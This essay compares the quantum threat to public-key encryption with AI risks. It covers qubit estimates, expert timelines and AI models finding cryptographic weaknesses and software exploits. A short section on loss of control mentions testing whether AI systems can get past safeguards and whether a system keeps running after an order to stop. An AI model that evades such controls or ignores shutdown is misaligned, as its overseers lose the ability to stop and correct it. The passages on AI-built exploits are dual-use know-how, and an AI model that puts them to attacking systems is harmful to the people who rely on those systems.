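Anyone can check Gidney's estimate of a million physical qubits. His design keeps 1,280 logical qubits in dense storage, using 430 physical qubits each, and another 131 in ordinary storage, using 1,352 each. A working area takes 170,352 more. The total is 897,864, which he rounds up to a million because he is a bit worried about one part of the design.

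Gidney saw no way to cut the figure by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. Other researchers have since made different assumptions. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists a design called Pinnacle, which needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, and one from Caltech that could run Shor's algorithm on as few as 10,000 atoms. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives a count of 22,593 qubits of a type that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. It also cites a much older design with an even lower count.

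| Year | Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1 percent error rate |
| 2021 | Multimode-memory design | 13,436 | 177 days | Processor plus a quantum memory |
| 2025 | Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| 2026 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |

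The 2021 row is a good reason not to read the table as a countdown, because researchers can nearly always reduce the number of qubits needed by allowing more time or assuming better hardware. The fall from 20 million to under a million is the most informative comparison because only the method changed.

Estimates of the quantum resources needed to break elliptic curves have fallen as well. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes, nearly a twentyfold reduction from earlier estimates. They thought it prudent to stop publishing improved attacks in detail, so they withheld the circuits and released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders verify the claim without learning the method. An independent group openly published a construction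 with similar resource requirements in June 2026, so withholding the circuits delayed public access to such an attack by a few months at most.

No existing machine comes close. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest current processors at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and demonstrations of logical qubits at no more than about a hundred. APNIC gives 35, the number in the worked example above, as an example of what current versions of Shor's algorithm can factor. Gidney's machine would need roughly 800 times as many qubits as IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor chip. The Caltech design would need only about eight or nine times as many as the largest atomic processor on the list, but those qubits would also have to work together, with few enough errors, for the whole computation. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain by a factor of about a hundred, but it can be expressed in known units, and one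 can say which hardware results would reduce that uncertainty.

### Probabilities and deadlines

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption in wide use. Canada's Global Risk Institute has published a yearly survey on when one might arrive since 2019. The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, came out in March 2026 and draws on answers from 26 experts. The average probability they gave for such a computer arriving was between 28 and 49 percent within 10 years and between 51 and 70 percent within 15. The 10-year average had been about 27 percent in 2022 and 31 percent in 2023, according to *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*.

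That edition also gave the experts a definition of the machine they were forecasting, which had to be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. Gidney's machine takes about five days, so it wouldn't count.

One reason for caution about these figures is that Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, a company that sells protection against quantum attacks, as the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses. The firm benefits if readers are worried, though that doesn't make the experts' answers wrong. The institute's earlier record also suggests that the danger has not simply been getting closer. In 2017, before the yearly survey began, the institute put the chance of a break in public-key cryptography by 2031 at 50 percent. The latest figures put even odds later, around 2035 to 2040, although the yearly probabilities have risen.

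Organizations are setting deadlines to replace encryption that quantum computers could break, though it is unclear when a capable machine will exist. A 2024 NIST draft would deprecate the vulnerable systems after 2030, meaning organizations should be moving off them, and disallow them after 2035. Gidney supports those dates even though he doesn't expect a big enough machine by 2030. "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow", he writes. In March 2026 Google set itself a target of 2029. Security Point Break's *Top 5 Biggest Stories at RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that Google cited progress in quantum computing and the risk that attackers are storing encrypted data now to decrypt later.

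That practice, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", is why a machine that doesn't exist yet can already be a problem. There is little public evidence of how common it is. Mothukuri and Parizi describe two incidents, in 2019 and 2020, in which traffic for European mobile networks and large American technology companies passed through Chinese and Russian state-linked operators for an hour or more. They acknowledge that configuration errors can cause such rerouting, and US agencies say only that adversaries may be harvesting data. Still, anyone with access to the network and a lot of storage can record traffic without any skill in cryptanalysis.

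Under Mosca's rule, some of an organization's data is already exposed if X + Y is greater than Z, where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the organization needs to migrate to new encryption, and Z is the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists.

Suppose an organization's data must stay secret for 10 years (X), migration takes 5 years (Y), and attackers will be able to break the current encryption in 8 years (Z). X + Y is 15, which exceeds Z by 7 years. A message sent in year 5, just before migration finishes, must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who recorded it can read it in year 8. A message sent today must stay secret until year 10, so it is exposed for 2 years, and even an overnight migration would come too late to protect it. If the data only had to stay secret for 3 years, X + Y would be 8 and the organization would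 finish migrating just in time.

Nobody knows Z, but the rule is still useful if we replace Z with a probability. An organization with X + Y = 15 is exposed if the machine arrives within 15 years, and the surveyed experts put the chance of that at 51 to 70 percent. Reducing the sum to 10 lowers the risk to between 28 and 49 percent. For signatures, X is effectively zero because an attacker cannot forge them retroactively, so the owner has Z years to finish migrating.

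### The same people on both threats

The Cryptographers' Panel at the annual RSA Conference in San Francisco is a rare setting where the same experts assess quantum computers and AI together. Shamir has been on the panel for years, and his views on the two have changed in very different ways.

In 2017 Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, was relaxed about both AI and quantum computing. Threatpost's *Cryptographers Dismiss AI, Quantum Computing Threats* quotes him as saying he "wouldn't lose too much sleep" over quantum computers. He thought AI would help defenders spot odd behaviour, but doubted it could ever find new software flaws for attackers, because that takes ingenuity and originality. Ron Rivest, another of RSA's inventors, was sceptical that either technology would have much impact. Dark Reading's *Best 11 Quotes From Cryptographers' Panel* reports that by 2021 Shamir was calling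 machine-learning systems "totally untrustworthy". He worried about deploying large systems when nobody understood them or knew how they could fail.

The 2023 panel took place a few months after ChatGPT's release. Shamir said that AI and cryptography had delivered on their promises but quantum computing hadn't, and might not for decades, according to Love (2023), in *RSA's Adi Shamir downplays quantum computing impact on encryption*. According to Schwartz (2023), in *RSA Cryptographers' Panel Talks Quantum Computing and AI*, Shamir thought a code-breaking quantum computer could well exist in 30 years, and that spy agencies would record today's traffic and wait for it. But he also thought that at least 99.99 percent of what people encrypt doesn't need to stay secret for 50 years, since most of it concerns everyday matters such as lunch. He said he had completely changed his mind about AI,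 and now expected criminals to use its perfect English to deceive people on a massive scale.

Other panellists took quantum computing more seriously. Radia Perlman, who works on network security, argued that defenders had to research the threat because attackers would, and that success would mean replacing all current public-key algorithms. In Love's account, Anne Dames of IBM expected the machines in 30 to 40 years but still wanted organizations to switch algorithms. Schwartz reports that she said longer keys might be enough, which looks doubtful given Gidney's later numbers.

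The disagreement is smaller than it looks, and is mainly over how much of the world's traffic is worth protecting. If Z is Shamir's 30 years and migration takes 5, an email about lunch is safe, but a state secret that must last 50 years could be exposed 25 years too early. Shamir likewise told anyone with data that must stay secret for more than 30 years not to rely on public-key cryptography. Someone who thinks a code-breaking quantum computer is decades away can therefore give a government the same advice as someone who expects one in ten years.

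ITPro's *RSAC Conference day two* reports that the 2025 panellists again discussed the quantum threat and agreed it was probably a decade or more away. Raluca Ada Popa, of Berkeley and Google DeepMind, warned about harvesting, in which attackers collect encrypted data now to decrypt later. Diffie said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and similar agencies have tape libraries going back decades, so people would be working on today's traffic for the rest of the century. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended hybrid encryption, which wraps the data in an old and a new scheme so that an attacker has to break both. Daksha Bhasker, a security architect who also reported on the panel in *Quantum Leaping Quantum Computers Not So Fast* (Bhasker, 2023), was in the audience. Bhasker thought the panel was divided over harvesting, and still regarded a quantum break within a decade as "the imagination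 of physicists". On AI, the panellists doubted that legislation could remove the risks, but thought governance could help manage some of the effects.

In March 2026 Shamir said he was "totally terrified" by what was going on, and spoke of an "explosive proliferation in agents", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. He was worried because agents need access to his files and appointments to be useful. "I don't even let my wife get access to this", he told the audience, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026). He said he could foresee many disasters. His concern was what happens when millions of people give that access to software nobody fully understands, and nothing in these reports suggests that he meant human extinction, or even a catastrophe on the scale of a war.

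Other cryptographers at the conference were calmer. Diffie and Song expected attackers to have the advantage for the next four to six years, and defenders to gain it later as AI automates more of security. Song had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so she is evidently optimistic about cybersecurity in the long run while still concerned about the worst outcomes.

Shamir's worry about AI in 2026 is close to the one he gave in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though more is at stake now that the systems can act. His alarm is therefore probably not just a reaction to everyone at the conference talking about agents while nobody has seen a quantum computer break anything. He has also tended to underestimate AI. He had doubted that it would ever find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software, but by 2025 a Google executive could tell the same conference about an AI agent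 that had done so. His estimate for quantum computers was 20 or 30 years in 2017 and 30 years in 2023, and so far nothing has proved him wrong. IEEE Cipher's *Editor's Letter* (2026) drew the same contrast that month: "Unlike quantum computing, AI agents are moving at breakneck speed."

### What is missing for loss of control

A large quantum computer would undermine most of the world's public-key encryption, yet most cryptographers discuss it without much alarm. I suspect this is because they can say what the failure would be, how far away it is, what to install instead and by when. The size of the harm seems a weaker explanation. It is far from clear that anyone can say the same things about loss of control of AI.

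Cryptographers can define the failure exactly. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) states the attack on RSA-2048 as a theorem that a computer can check, with an explicit chance of success and a count of the resources needed. Its baseline, an earlier circuit, needs about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion of the most resource-intensive operations. Loss of control is defined in words, and the definition depends on whether people can "readily" stop a system. Two observers of the same incident could disagree about that. A sharper test is possible for a single system, such as whether it keeps running after its operator orders it to stop. Writing one is much harder for the gradual version in the *International AI Safety Report*, where people stop exercising oversight because decisions come too fast.

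The security margin for RSA-2048 is the gap between the number of qubits an attack needs and the number that exist. For AI, researchers can partly measure what systems can do now, since bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some of the abilities a system would need to evade control. But nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to succeed. The equivalent in cryptography would be knowing how many qubits today's machines have, but not whether breaking RSA takes ten thousand or ten billion. Researchers could partly address this by letting an AI system attack a particular set of safeguards and recording how often it gets through. That would give a margin only for that system and those safeguards, and it might not hold for the next model.

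Replacements for vulnerable encryption are available but imperfect. NIST says that three post-quantum standards, algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum attack, are ready to use. But SIKE, another promising candidate, was broken. Panellists in 2023 were also uneasy that the four algorithms NIST had picked relied on similar mathematics. Diffie has said, in Communications of the ACM, that the field still lacks a theory "that gives us real confidence in cryptography". Some assets can't be migrated at all. Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoin secured by an old type of lock that exposes the public key, and nobody can move the coins whose owners have lost their private keys.

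There is no equivalent product to install for AI. An organization can go back to ordinary software or human staff, but it then loses what the AI was doing for it. Adding more safeguards most resembles hybrid encryption, which is strong because its two layers use unrelated mathematics. Safeguards around an AI system give less assurance if several of them depend on the same model, or on similar models that miss the same problems.

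NIST and Google could set deadlines for replacing vulnerable cryptography without knowing when a quantum computer will be able to break it, because they know what work organizations have to finish. A government could also set a deadline for preparing for advanced AI, but it would struggle to say what everyone should have installed by then.

The quantum threat had none of this at the start. Shor published his algorithm in 1994, and the oldest estimate that Gidney treats as comparable with his own dates from 2012. NIST picked its first four algorithms in 2022 and drafted its deadlines in 2024. Loss of control may be at the stage that quantum code-breaking had reached in the 1990s, when the danger was clear in outline but nobody could measure it. But cryptographers could take thirty years to prepare because no quantum computer in that time could break a key that anybody used, whereas people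 are already giving AI agents access to their files.

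## AI that finds weaknesses in cryptography

Quantum computers may break today's public-key encryption in the coming decades. AI models have already weakened a few cryptographic designs using ordinary hardware. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that both weaknesses are in the mathematical designs, unlike the coding errors the model had found earlier, so every correct implementation has them. Nobody had to change software in use, because no product relied on HAWK and the AES attack doesn't work on the full cipher.

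### The HAWK attack

HAWK was a proposed way to sign software, documents and web certificates so that a quantum computer couldn't forge the signature. Its main attraction was efficiency. NIST picked its first schemes for this purpose in 2022 and asked for more candidates the same year. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the nine schemes still under consideration that May, and it was the only one that used lattices.

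A lattice is a regular grid of points, and HAWK's has hundreds of dimensions. An attacker who can find short enough steps between its points can build a working private key, but the computation needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A symmetry is a way of moving the grid that leaves it looking the same, as a quarter turn does to a sheet of graph paper. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that a certain kind of symmetry would let an attacker do the hard part of the attack in about half as many dimensions. They knew of no suitable symmetry in HAWK, but Mythos found one. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, NIST had already asked researchers to look harder at this part of the design.

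The attack has recovered keys only for HAWK-256, a deliberately small version that the designers published as a target. Anthropic says the attack takes 2^38 operations, down from 2^64, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. An attack 67 million times slower would take about 28,000 years on the same server. The research paper's table gives 2^62 and 2^38 operations for the core step, which would reduce the 28,000 years to about 7,000. The recovered key isn't identical to the owner's, but it produces signatures that NIST's reference software accepts.

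HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the versions meant for real use, remain impractical to attack. The estimated cost falls from 2^150 to at most 2^108 for the first and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for the second. These are cautious upper limits, and the rules of thumb in HAWK's own specification put the new costs nearer 2^81 and 2^147, which roughly matches Anthropic's claim of halving the key strength. The difference matters for HAWK-512 because a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten million years for 2^108 operations but only about four weeks for 2^81, ignoring the very large memory that such attacks need. Nobody has tried the attack, but it would be hard for a designer to still consider that margin comfortable.

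Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage fees. The person supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't a lattice specialist, and mostly gave project-management advice. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another found a way to exploit it.

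Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they helped verify it before it became public. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor, reports that another cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of the announcement, and that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme after about 17 hours. The team could have doubled the key size instead, but then HAWK would have lost the efficiency that was the reason for choosing it. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* quotes Sophie Schmieg, a cryptographer at Google, as saying "Basically, HAWK is dead." Encryption Consulting reports that NIST has since marked the scheme as withdrawn.

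A second attack on HAWK suggests that the ability to find such weaknesses isn't limited to one company's model. An anonymous preprint dated 17 July described a weaker attack that used different mathematics, and Hengyi Luo later told NIST's forum that he had produced it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and little human guidance. For HAWK-512, Anthropic's method requires solving a problem in 257 dimensions, while Luo's requires 385.

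### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge its security margin. The best theoretical attack on seven rounds dated from 2013.

That method builds an enormous table of intermediate results, guesses nine bytes of key material, and looks for a match in the table. Mythos devised a fingerprint for the table entries that stays the same whatever one of those bytes is, so the attacker no longer has to guess it. Because a byte has 256 possible values, this makes the search 256 times shorter. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, and the model had to find further shortcuts to avoid losing the gain. The running time fell from 2^99 operations to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, a speed-up of about 190 to 830 times, which Anthropic rounds to 200 to 800.

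The attack still needs an impractical amount of data. The attacker has to get the owner of the secret key to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, each 16 bytes long, for a total of about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes. A machine encrypting a billion billion messages a second would take about 1.3 million years to produce them, and storing them would take 650 billion billion one-terabyte drives. Because the data requirement is larger than the old running time, cutting the running time alone achieves little. The paper also describes a version of the attack that balances the two, which reduces the complexity from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

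The attack reaches only seven of AES-128's ten rounds, as did the 2013 attack, so it does not affect the full cipher. Measured in rounds, the security margin is still three. The best attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key.

The AES result was also much harder to check. Nobody can run the attack to test it, so two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. The model had found the main idea after about three days. Early runs had ended with messages that there was nothing easy left to find in the most studied cipher, and a researcher had to keep telling the model to look for something publishable.

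Anthropic's follow-up experiments on other ciphers are preliminary, but one result is more striking than the AES result. It concerns LEA, an internationally standardized 24-round cipher for devices with little computing power. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos produced an attack on the same number of rounds that needs fewer than 2^30, a reduction by a factor of about 300 billion billion, and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. The attack does not extend to LEA's remaining 11 rounds.

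### A test with 191 tasks

A company can choose which successes to publish, so two good attacks don't establish how often AI models succeed. The figure of $100,000 per result also leaves out any failed attempts on other ciphers. CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with academics from ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, is a more systematic test. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*. The benchmark's designers tested five models from three developers on 191 tasks from six families of cryptographic design, most of them entries in four past NIST competitions.

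| Tier | Contents | What the models broke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schemes with a known practical break | 65 to 86 percent |
| 2, at full strength | Schemes with no known practical break | 6 to 12 schemes |
| 2, scaled down | Weakened versions of those schemes | 24 to 61 versions |
| 3 | Designs in real use, at the frontier of research | No figure in the summary |

The benchmark uses cryptanalysis partly because a program can check a practical attack automatically, for instance by testing whether it recovers the right key. A practical attack is a much stronger result than the attack on seven-round AES, which is only theoretical.

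The first-tier scores are the least informative, because the models may have read about the known attacks during training. The full-strength breaks in the second tier are harder to attribute to training data. Two Claude models independently found how to recover the whole 128-bit key of SpoC, a design for encrypting and authenticating data, with two queries. Another model found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a scheme for exchanging keys, and turned it into a working attack. Both flaws were new, as far as the researchers knew. Neither scheme became a deployed standard, so cryptographers had less reason to study them than to study AES.

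One of the five models, GLM-5.2, has open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Because every model scored at least 65 percent in the first tier, restricting access to Mythos wouldn't stop attackers from using AI for basic cryptanalysis.

### How cryptographers read the results

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, responded the next day on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He thought the HAWK result was very meaningful and the AES result a small increment, and he wasn't sure the AES speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail. The HAWK attack concerned him because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already had, and he thinks AI excels at that kind of work.

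Green is more confident about symmetric (shared-key) ciphers than about public-key cryptography. Designers can deliberately make symmetric ciphers messy and hard to untangle. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem with a shortcut for the key's owner, and people have found only a handful of suitable problems. He doubts that enough researchers have studied even the older schemes, such as RSA, to rule out a good attack.

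The July results only partly support Green's confidence in symmetric ciphers. AES held up well, but SpoC, also a symmetric design, was broken at full strength, and LEA was weakened far more than AES. His confidence seems justified for symmetric ciphers that experts have attacked for decades, but less so for the rest. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* argues that the real risk is in proprietary ciphers inside industrial equipment and embedded devices, which may have gone unbroken because no competent person has examined them.

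Green also thinks checking has become the bottleneck. Models produce real results, but they are even better at producing results that only look real, and experts have to tell them apart. On the NIST forum, Markku-Juhani Saarinen proposed that anyone announcing an AI-assisted attack should include a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration against a smaller target. But the bottleneck protects defenders less than it may seem to because, as Green says, an attack that runs is easy to check. Somebody who finds a practical break will know it within hours. The results that take longer to check are mostly theoretical improvements that criminals couldn't use.

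Jon Callas, another cryptographer, was less impressed. In a mailing-list message about the AES attack (*Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, 2026), he called it "a real result, but it's not a big deal", and said it wouldn't have been publishable if a human had done it. He compared it to a dog that plays checkers and always loses, though he expects AI to improve. Callas was judging the attack by its effect on AES, which is close to nil, and Green agrees with him about that. Green bases his larger claims mostly on HAWK and on his own work with these models, which had improved measurably within five months. He still finds that the models go from helpful to clueless at a fairly sharp line, but that the line is moving.

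Schneier called the results early, but "definitely something to watch". *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* corrects a 2025 article by the same author, which said AI would attack software and its users but never the mathematics. He had pictured a neural network trained to spot patterns in encrypted data, an approach that still looks hopeless. He had hardly considered a model that reads the research literature, forms hypotheses and runs its own experiments.

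Green was optimistic because AI has arrived while the world is already replacing its public-key cryptography and cryptographers are still choosing among the candidates. HAWK's failure supports his argument, because it came before anyone used the scheme. The argument is weaker for schemes already in use, one of which came under scrutiny four months later.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, written with unreleased Claude models. The most prominent describes a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Rumours had spread for days that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption. The rumours grew when an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a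 new panel of 21 cryptographers who had not yet explained what they were reviewing.

Anthropic had sent drafts to several of the panel's members two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is far slower than existing ones against the standards as people use them, and that even those are far from practical. The advance is in how the running time grows as the problem gets larger.

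As a simplified example of the difference, suppose one attack takes 2^(n/4) operations and another takes n^(log n), with the logarithm in base 2. At n = 256 both take 2^64. At n = 1,024 the first takes 2^256 and the second only 2^100. The number of operations in the new attack grows roughly like the second, but from a much higher starting point. CIRG says that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. One of the designs for breaking RSA-2048 needs about 2.7 billion of its most resource-intensive operations. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks of that size, so they never reach the larger n at which the attack does well.

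The result still counts somewhat against the standards. Both use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient, and the attack exploits that regularity. Anthropic says it is now somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run, although it still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon. The other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower. A footnote in CIRG's assessment mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and draw on a mathematical result from OpenAI. CIRG describes their advantage as slight and does not estimate the computing resources they would need at real key sizes.

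Some of CIRG's members have a stake in lattice cryptography because they build lattice schemes for a living, and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both standards. That work also makes them some of the people best able to see a flaw. They told NIST to prioritize standards based on other mathematics, which runs against their own interest.

Green had named lattices in July as an area where AI was likely to make progress. But ML-KEM, unlike HAWK, is in heavy use. Cloudflare says post-quantum encryption already protects 73 percent of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

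### Has AI made the migration dates obsolete?

Some people in the industry took these results to mean that the timetable for replacing old encryption no longer holds. Alex Pruden runs Project Eleven, which works on post-quantum security for digital assets. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), he says that institutions can no longer assume today's algorithms will stay secure for decades. Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) tells organizations to expect faster cryptographic change. Mandich (2026), in *The Era of Mathematical Zero Days*, goes further, arguing that better algorithms won't be enough and the architecture has to change. Project Eleven, Entrust and Qrypt, for which Mandich was writing, all sell products or services that customers would want more of if they believed these claims.

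The claim combines two worries that call for different responses. AI might help people break the old schemes sooner, which would make the migration deadlines too late. Or it might break the new schemes, which would mean organizations are spending a great deal of money to adopt something unsafe. A little evidence supports the first worry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a paper of 23 November in which AI-assisted optimization made the quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient in theory. The lattice attack lends support to the second, but CIRG points out that a quantum computer could break the old schemes with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. An organization that postponed its migration because of the lattice papers would therefore be keeping the weaker schemes.

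Government agencies reached the same conclusion and asked for faster migration. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, so the dates still stand, but as the latest acceptable ones.

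On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies didn't say which cryptography, only that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way to attack RSA or elliptic curves with ordinary computers. He also said the NSA might just be worried about lattice-based cryptography.

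If Carter's first guess were right, it would be far more serious than anything Anthropic has published, but the public evidence for it is weak. The NSA issued its own call for faster migration on the same day, but it had a more ordinary reason, since one of its deadlines fell on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA also kept recommending lattice-based standards, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought they were about to fail.

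The sellers are more credible when they recommend crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system around it. CIRG, the NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which have nothing to sell, also recommend it.

### What a cryptographic catastrophe would take

AI cryptanalysis would be catastrophic if someone used it to find a practical break of a widely deployed scheme that had no tested substitute. No known result comes close to meeting all three conditions.

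| Design | Practical attack at full strength | In wide use | Tested substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpoC | Yes | No | Yes |
| HAWK | No | No | Yes |
| AES-128 | No | Yes | Yes |
| ML-KEM | No | Increasingly | Only in part |

ML-KEM is the main concern. NIST has chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup, but HQC is still unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). Signatures are in a better position because NIST has already standardized SLH-DSA, which doesn't use lattices.

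If somebody broke ML-KEM with an ordinary computer tomorrow, most organizations could return to elliptic curves, which remain safe until a large enough quantum computer exists. Hybrid connections, which use both, would stay protected until then. Recorded traffic that only ML-KEM protected would be exposed, and the repair would be very expensive. A flaw in ML-KEM would be more dangerous once quantum computers can break elliptic curves and other older schemes, because key exchange would then depend on whatever backup was ready.

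Green mentions a worse possibility that cryptographers call Minicrypt, a hypothetical world in which symmetric ciphers work but public-key encryption is impossible because every problem it might be built on turns out to be easy to solve. Strangers could no longer agree on a secret key over the internet. Banks and governments could still deliver keys by courier or build them into cards and phones, and signatures like SLH-DSA's would still work, since they need only the messy kind of mathematics that Green trusts. The economic damage could be enormous. It is less clear that the harm would match that of a major war, because people would die only indirectly, through the failure of hospitals, payments or power supplies, and courier delivery of keys could begin the same day.

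The harm would depend largely on who found the flaw. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers more than a month's notice, and its report says researchers, industry and governments still have to work out what to do if a model breaks something people rely on. An intelligence agency could afford many attempts at $100,000 each and would have good reason to keep a success secret. Defenders would then start replacing the algorithm only when they noticed the damage. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, whose author advises companies on such changes, says most of his clients would need years. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the agency's warning that the cryptography a device uses to check its own firmware may be impossible to update after purchase, in which case the owner would have to buy a new device.

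## AI as an attacker's tool: from a software flaw to a catastrophe

Attackers rarely try to break encryption mathematically, because they can usually find a flaw in ordinary software or steal a password instead. AI models have become very good at finding software flaws, and some practitioners worry that this ability could lead to a catastrophe without any further breakthrough. That would take six steps. AI finds a flaw, turns it into a working attack, and uses it to take over an organization's network. Somebody then does the same to a great many organizations, the damage stops services that people need to stay alive, and nobody can restore those services in time. Researchers have demonstrated the first three steps, at least under test conditions. The last three are mostly inference, and past cyber disasters are the best guide to them.

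### Finding a flaw and making it work

The evidence for the first link was already strong in 2025. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) write in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that the AI company XBOW took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven teams' systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing.

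Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the HAWK attack, to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and has fixed them, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*. The same essay notes that a company called Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models, so restricting Mythos is no more effective here than it is for cryptanalysis. Defenders can use it first on their own code. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, tried this on government software in a pilot and found hundreds of potential problems, as techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports. Somebody still has to check which of them an attacker could use.

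A flaw becomes dangerous when somebody writes an exploit, a working attack that uses it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a benchmark called ExploitBench from 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It measures how far a model gets towards controlling the computer when it starts from one of these flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent.

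OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it tested the model on 20 more V8 flaws that had only recently become public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and used them in an attack. These zero-days are better evidence of Astra's ability than its high score on known flaws, as was true of the new flaws in CryptanalysisBench.

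### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
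- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, when a person gives it only a general goal.

A model reaches the level below, "High", if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. By 7 August it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

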